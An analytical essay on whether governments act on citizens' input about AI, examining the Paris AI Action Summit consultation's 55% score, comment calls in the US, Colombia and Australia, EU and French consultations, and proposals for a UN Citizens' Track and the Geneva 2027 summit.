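In February 2025 The Future Society published *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?*, which concluded that the summit had implemented 55% of the recommendations. The gaps included risk thresholds and corporate accountability, for which the assessment reported citizen support of 68% and 77% respectively.

Neither appears under that name among the 15 popular ideas in Make.org's report. The closest is the call for stronger legal frameworks, which got 81%. The two percentages presumably come from individual proposals, or from broader ideas that The Future Society matched to the experts' wording. Either way, someone had to decide which votes counted as support for which recommendation.

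The score also depends on judgment. Fifteen yes-or-no verdicts cannot produce 55%, because eight successes would make 53% and nine would make 60%. The calculation must therefore involve partial credit, weights or a different number of items, and these choices can change the result. For example, if a summit fully delivered five of 15 recommendations, partly delivered seven and ignored three, it would score 45% with quarter credit for each partial success, 57% with half credit and 68% with three-quarters credit.

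The Future Society had helped run the consultation and had led the half that produced the recommendations. It had a reason to give a high score, which would suggest that its work had mattered, and a reason to give a low one, which would support its case for further action. To its credit, it reported failures on two of the most demanding items, but an outside assessor would still have been more convincing.

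A larger problem is that the score measures whether the summit's outcomes agreed with the recommendations, not whether the recommendations caused them. One of the successes, the International AI Safety Report, would have come out even if nobody had voted on Make.org. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* notes that the British government commissioned the report, a survey of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, at the 2023 Bletchley summit with the support of some 30 countries, including France. Before the Paris meeting, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* already listed it among the core initiatives of the earlier summits.

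In the invented summit example, suppose governments had begun three of the five completed items before the consultation opened. The consultation could then claim at most 37% instead of 57%, and even that assumes nobody else had asked for the remaining items.

A background text from the Élysée, the French president's office (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2025), describes how the summit's outcomes took shape. Five groups, with more than 700 participants from governments, companies, research and non-profits, had met regularly since the summer of 2024. They started before the citizens' platform opened in September, and well before the organisers planned to deliver their summary in December.

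The leaderboard is the most likely case of the consultation influencing the summit. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) lists an "AI Energy Score Leaderboard" among the initiatives launched at the summit, along with observatories to study AI's effects on work and a foundation called CurrentAI. The leaderboard closely resembles the experts' "GreenAI Leaderboard", and the match is much more specific than a shared interest in the environment. But experts often recommend projects they know colleagues are already preparing. A dated plan for the leaderboard would settle whether the project or the consultation came first.

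### The summit's own account

The summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of 60 signatories, does not mention the consultation. It refers to citizens only once, in a remark that AI affects them. This is only weak evidence that the summit ignored citizens, because dozens of governments had to agree on the wording, and few would have cared about crediting a consultation run from Paris.

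In the statement, the signatories welcome an observatory on AI's energy use and support a network of observatories on jobs. These match the citizens' worries about both subjects, but participants wanted protection for workers, which goes well beyond studying job losses. Participants also wanted content made by AI to be clearly labelled, but the signatories promise only to "continue the work on AI transparency". They set no risk thresholds. They "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but include no way to check whether companies keep them, which the proposed report card was meant to do.

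*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that many civil society organisations were extremely disappointed with the statement and with the summit's focus on speeding up AI. Their disappointment is compatible with a score of 55%, since the summit did best on research and new initiatives and worst on constraints for AI companies, and the constraints mattered most to groups worried about safety.

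The presidency did mention the consultation elsewhere. The Élysée text argues that open processes are needed to make decisions on AI "informed and legitimate", and cites the consultation as one of several examples, with "several thousand contributions". That number is puzzling because citizens submitted 575 proposals and the organisers consulted just over 200 experts, while adding the voters takes the total past 11,000. The presidency thus used the consultation there to support the summit's legitimacy without naming any decision that the contributions changed.

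The organisers have also overstated what the citizens' votes support. On the second day of the summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) held a side event with The Future Society and others, where Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society presented the consultation's results. Participants then proposed ways to fill the remaining gaps, and Jeanmaire and colleagues asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten of these proposals. Legally binding "red lines" for dangerous AI systems came first and regular summits last. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small but call the result "a clear mandate". They also thank the 11,000 citizens for having informed it, although those citizens had finished voting three months earlier and never saw the ten proposals.

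A few days before the summit, Renaissance Numérique's open letter *Global AI governance* (2025) praised the consultation but warned that organisers too often hear civil society after the decisions, in a "tick-the-box manner". The signatories wanted the summit's participants to accept a duty to respond to contributions. This would have taken little work in Paris. The presidency could have answered each of the 15 recommendations in a sentence or two, stating whether the summit would adopt it, had already planned it or had rejected it, and why. Answering "already planned" for the safety report would have been more informative than counting the report towards the score.

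## When do governments act on what citizens tell them about AI?

The sponsors in Belgium and Paris published little about what they did with the views they collected. Several other governments have published more, which makes it easier to see where in the process citizens' advice stops having an effect.

### Three governments ask for comments

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three public calls for comment on AI. The US asked about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, Colombia about a national roadmap for AI, and Australia about a discussion paper on responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno listed everyone who responded to each call and grouped them by how they described themselves. They also checked how officials advertised the call, what background material officials supplied, and whether officials showed what they did with the answers.

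The study covers these three countries partly because their governments had published the comments. Canada does not publish comments, for privacy reasons. If it also withheld them in its 2025 consultation on its AI strategy, outsiders cannot check any official summary against what people wrote.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
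| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Largest group | Individuals (241) | Academics (42) | Individuals (161) |
| What officials published | A report that did not show how comments had shaped it | A final roadmap with no changes marked | An interim response that linked concerns to measures |

About one in a million Americans and one in 50,000 Australians responded. Colombia's science ministry heard from three civil society organisations and only one person classed simply as an individual. The ministry had released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find.

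The American respondents were probably people who already cared whether AI models should be open, so the problem was self-selection more than privileged access. Aaronson and Moreno describe them as insiders because the agency in charge advertised the call mainly through speeches in Washington and an official register. The call also had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which would put off most people. But "insiders" is an odd word for a group that was three-quarters individuals, some of whom gave their occupation as "artist" or "systems engineer".

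Australia's government tried hardest, holding 12 live events with 549 attendances, although it did not release details of who came. It may also have been lucky with the timing. A royal commission was reporting on Robodebt, a scheme in which the state had unlawfully reclaimed welfare payments using automated methods, so Australians had a recent reason to care about algorithms in government.

### What the officials changed

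In a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, the head of the American agency said it had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation ended. Officials can read 73 responses in six days, so the speed does not prove that they ignored them, and the ministry later told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. But the final document kept the draft's structure and content, and nobody outside the ministry can tell which comments, if any, influenced it.

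Australia's interim response cited some of the submissions it was answering, including those from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. Respondents had asked for specialised oversight of AI, and the government set up a temporary group of experts to advise on guardrails.

Aaronson and Moreno rate all three governments on a scale used by public participation professionals, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. They conclude that each informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none was responsive. This seems slightly too harsh on Australia and too kind to the United States and Colombia. On that scale, a government that consults people also promises to tell them how their input influenced the decision, and only Australia told them. Its expert group can also be traced to the consultation, but this was a small change,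 since the group's work ended in September 2024 and companies as well as citizens had asked for more expertise.

### From 23 recommendations to a policy paper

The European Commission's panel on virtual worlds had a much better chance of influencing policy than a comment form did. Its 150 members submitted 23 recommendations in April 2023, when the responsible department was about to publish a strategy on the subject. The strategy came out that July as a communication, a type of policy paper.

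Petit and Oleart report that the communication acknowledged the panel but kept most of the panel's input separate. It cited the recommendations when referring to specific points or to support its own arguments. The Commission also aligned the strategy with the Digital Decade, the EU's existing programme for skills, business, infrastructure and governance. The Commission had been holding workshops on virtual reality since 2021, mainly with companies and academics.

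As with the 55% score for the Paris summit, agreement does not show that the panel had influence. Petit and Oleart describe no measure that the Commission adopted or dropped because of the panel.

The Commission could easily agree with the recommendations without changing course. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, as secondary to a scheme of rewards. Several called for close cooperation between companies, researchers and the EU institutions.

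The organisers are partly responsible for this vagueness. On the first weekend, participants put questions to a committee of experts, who answered in a short session at the end, alongside an improvisational theatre troupe that gave "comedic" answers. On the last weekend, someone was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. People who aren't sure what they are regulating will struggle to write rules specific enough for a company to break.

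The Commission held an online feedback event for participants in February 2024, ten months after the panel finished and seven months after the strategy appeared. By then, officials could explain the Commission's choices, but participants could no longer influence them. If officials had reported back on a draft in June 2023, participants could have pointed out any recommendation that officials had misread or left out.

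### France asks again

French public bodies kept consulting people about AI after the Paris summit. The Make.org consultation *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* ran from June to October 2025. The postal service, a state-owned financial institution, a national research institute, a consulting firm and a technology trade fair initiated it, with the ministry for AI as a partner. The 33,922 participants submitted 1,025 proposals and cast 102,236 votes, or three each. The summit consultation had fewer participants but more votes, at ten each.

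These organisers, unlike the summit's, published a regional breakdown of the votes, and it matches the population fairly well. The Paris region, for instance, cast 17% of the votes and has 18% of the people. Men cast 57% of the votes, and people over 65 cast fewer than their share.

The most popular ideas were again broad ones, such as protecting personal data and keeping humans in control. The answers on public services were more useful. A proposal to use AI to make services faster and more accessible, under ethical and transparent control, got 52% agreement and 37% disagreement. A proposal to hand every possible public service task to AI, to cut costs, got 36% agreement and 44% disagreement. Voters in the summit consultation had also been wary of using AI to save money. Neither group was a random sample, but the two consultations gave ministers some evidence that automation meant to cut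 costs would meet resistance. The published results record no commitment from the ministry to respond to them.

France's council on AI and digital affairs, which advises the government independently, promised to base its 2026 opinions and recommendations on the results of a consultation held from 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026. The official summary, *Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, 2026), reports 6,122 participants. Managers and professionals made up 45% of them, and manual workers 0.4%, or about 25 people.

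This imbalance matters, but it changes the results for some questions only slightly. 44% of participants associated digital technology and AI with enthusiasm, and the share was 15 points higher among senior managers and professionals than among everyone else. If that group had made up 20% of participants instead of 45%, the overall share would have been about 40%. Reweighting, like quotas, does little to correct for differences in interest. It also cannot show what manual workers as a whole would have said, because 25 volunteers are too few to represent millions.

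The greater weakness of the council's promise is that the council can only advise. Some participants asked it for bans and penalties, and the analysts noted that these participants seemed to confuse its powers with the government's. Others doubted that it could influence public decisions at all. Even if the council keeps its promise in full by writing opinions on the subjects people chose, the government can ignore those opinions.

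The most popular option for involving the public was for the council to publish accessible accounts of its work, which 57% of participants supported, while 46% wanted citizens chosen by lot to join its working groups. The council could do both without waiting for a minister to act.

### A duty to answer

On average across OECD countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to a survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite. A legal duty to respond, created before anyone knows what the citizens will say, can make a consultation harder to ignore. Belgium's German-speaking community, a region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament and government, created such a duty by decree in 2019.

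Suppose residents there are worried about software that marks pupils' essays. Residents and politicians can both propose the topic, but a standing citizens' council decides which topics to take up. Its 24 members come from earlier citizens' assemblies and serve limited terms. If the council picks this topic, it convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 residents chosen by lot. They hear from experts, discuss the subject over several meetings and recommend, say, that a teacher must check every mark the software gives.

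The assembly presents its recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the education minister then have to say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any they reject. They discuss their answer with the citizens at a second public meeting. At a third, within a year, the committee and the minister account for what they have done since. The citizens' council follows the process throughout.

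The politicians can still refuse. They might say that checking every mark would cost too much, and that decision could be final. But parents and teachers who did not take part would know the reason and could dispute it at the next election. This partly answers Lafont's objection that a mini-public gives reasons only to its own members. Letting a citizens' council set the agenda also addresses a problem that replies cannot fix, because a sponsor that sets a narrow question can answer every recommendation honestly and still avoid the subject people cared about most.

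The Belgian foreign ministry could have used much of this for its 2024 panel on AI. The prime minister's invitation to discuss the citizens' vision depended on his goodwill and on his staying in office. A decree would also have applied to his successor.

The arrangement would be harder to use in an open online consultation. A minister can write a reasoned answer to 23 recommendations but not to 1,025 proposals, so someone has to condense the proposals first. Whoever condenses them decides what gets an answer, and would need to publish the method and let participants challenge the result.

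A duty to answer citizens is also useful only as far as the official who answers has the power to act. The German-speaking community runs its own schools, so its minister can order teachers to check the marks. But the minister, like a city that runs a hospital, has no say over how a foreign company trains the model behind the software.

### A Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Campaigners now want to connect citizens' assemblies to global negotiations, where no single authority can enforce the results. They are targeting the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all UN member states, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

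In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes a Citizens' Track that would link local discussions of AI to the Dialogue and the AI summits. Davies asks leaders to create "docking points", places in these forums where officials would hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. Funders would pay for community assemblies and the institutions needed to connect them, and practitioners would supply reliable material for the discussions.

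A docking point is weaker than the German-speaking community's decree. It would require officials to make room for citizens' evidence and engage with it, but a short side meeting could count as engagement. A duty to publish a written reply would show whether officials had seriously considered the evidence. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so it could not promise to carry out a recommendation, but its co-chairs could record which recommendations governments had supported or opposed, and why.

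The assemblies would also provide different evidence from a panel chosen by lot. CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement for a workshop on the project, describes them as "independently organised gatherings" with flexible activities. A mosque, a trade union or a school could hold one. A few hundred meetings might reveal problems officials have never heard of, especially in places where people are offline and could not vote on a website. But like an open platform, they could not show how common an opinion is.

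If the July meeting adopted the proposal in any form, its official summary does not make this prominent. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs identified emerging convergence: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", but this usually means involving organisations. More than 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

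Even those organisations had trouble reaching governments. Five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that opportunities to engage governments directly "remained limited", and that women and Indigenous Peoples were among those insufficiently represented. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a related event in Geneva concluded that global AI governance had created places to talk but had not shown how people's input shaped the outcomes. A village assembly with no lobbyist in Geneva would be at a greater disadvantage than these coalitions.

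The UN offers a Partnerships Hub, where governments and other groups can submit initiatives connected to the Dialogue. The United Nations in Afghanistan describes it as a "voluntary space", and the organisers will feature selected entries on the Dialogue's website. The Citizens' Track could use it for publicity, but a listing would not oblige a government to read an assembly's conclusions.

A more immediate obstacle is that the next steps had no dedicated budget in late July 2026, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), an update from the non-profit that serves as the campaign's interim secretariat. The organisers were planning a small delivery unit and hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They planned to write the assembly toolkit in October, which would leave about six months to find hosts, hold the meetings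 and combine the results. A few dozen well-documented assemblies would probably be more persuasive than several hundred that each asked a different question.

### The Geneva summit in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June, seven weeks after the New York meeting. Its government is preparing with a series of events and consultations called Road to Geneva. These are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The announced plans do not include a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

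Organised groups have already had some access to preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* records that an early consultation received 55 written submissions and that its organisers sent their findings to a Swiss government forum in April 2026. In May, the Federal Office of Communications co-hosted an online workshop with more than 65 participants. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) lists what participants wanted, including travel funding, a role in setting the agenda and openness about how their contributions affected decisions. They also proposed a public register of the summit's commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each.

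Such a register would help citizens as well as organisations. If a government promised in Geneva to label AI-generated content by a certain date, anyone could check whether it had. But a register that begins with the summit's promises would not show which requests the governments had turned down. To show that, the Swiss would need to list the recommendations they received before the summit and answer each one.

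According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government expects the main event to cost around 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors' money will not affect the agenda or the political outcomes. This is its only promise about outside influence. It would protect the summit from sponsors' influence, but it gives citizens no influence of their own. The Swiss would have time to reply in June to whatever the community assemblies send to New York in May, but the plans announced in August do not commit them to doing so.
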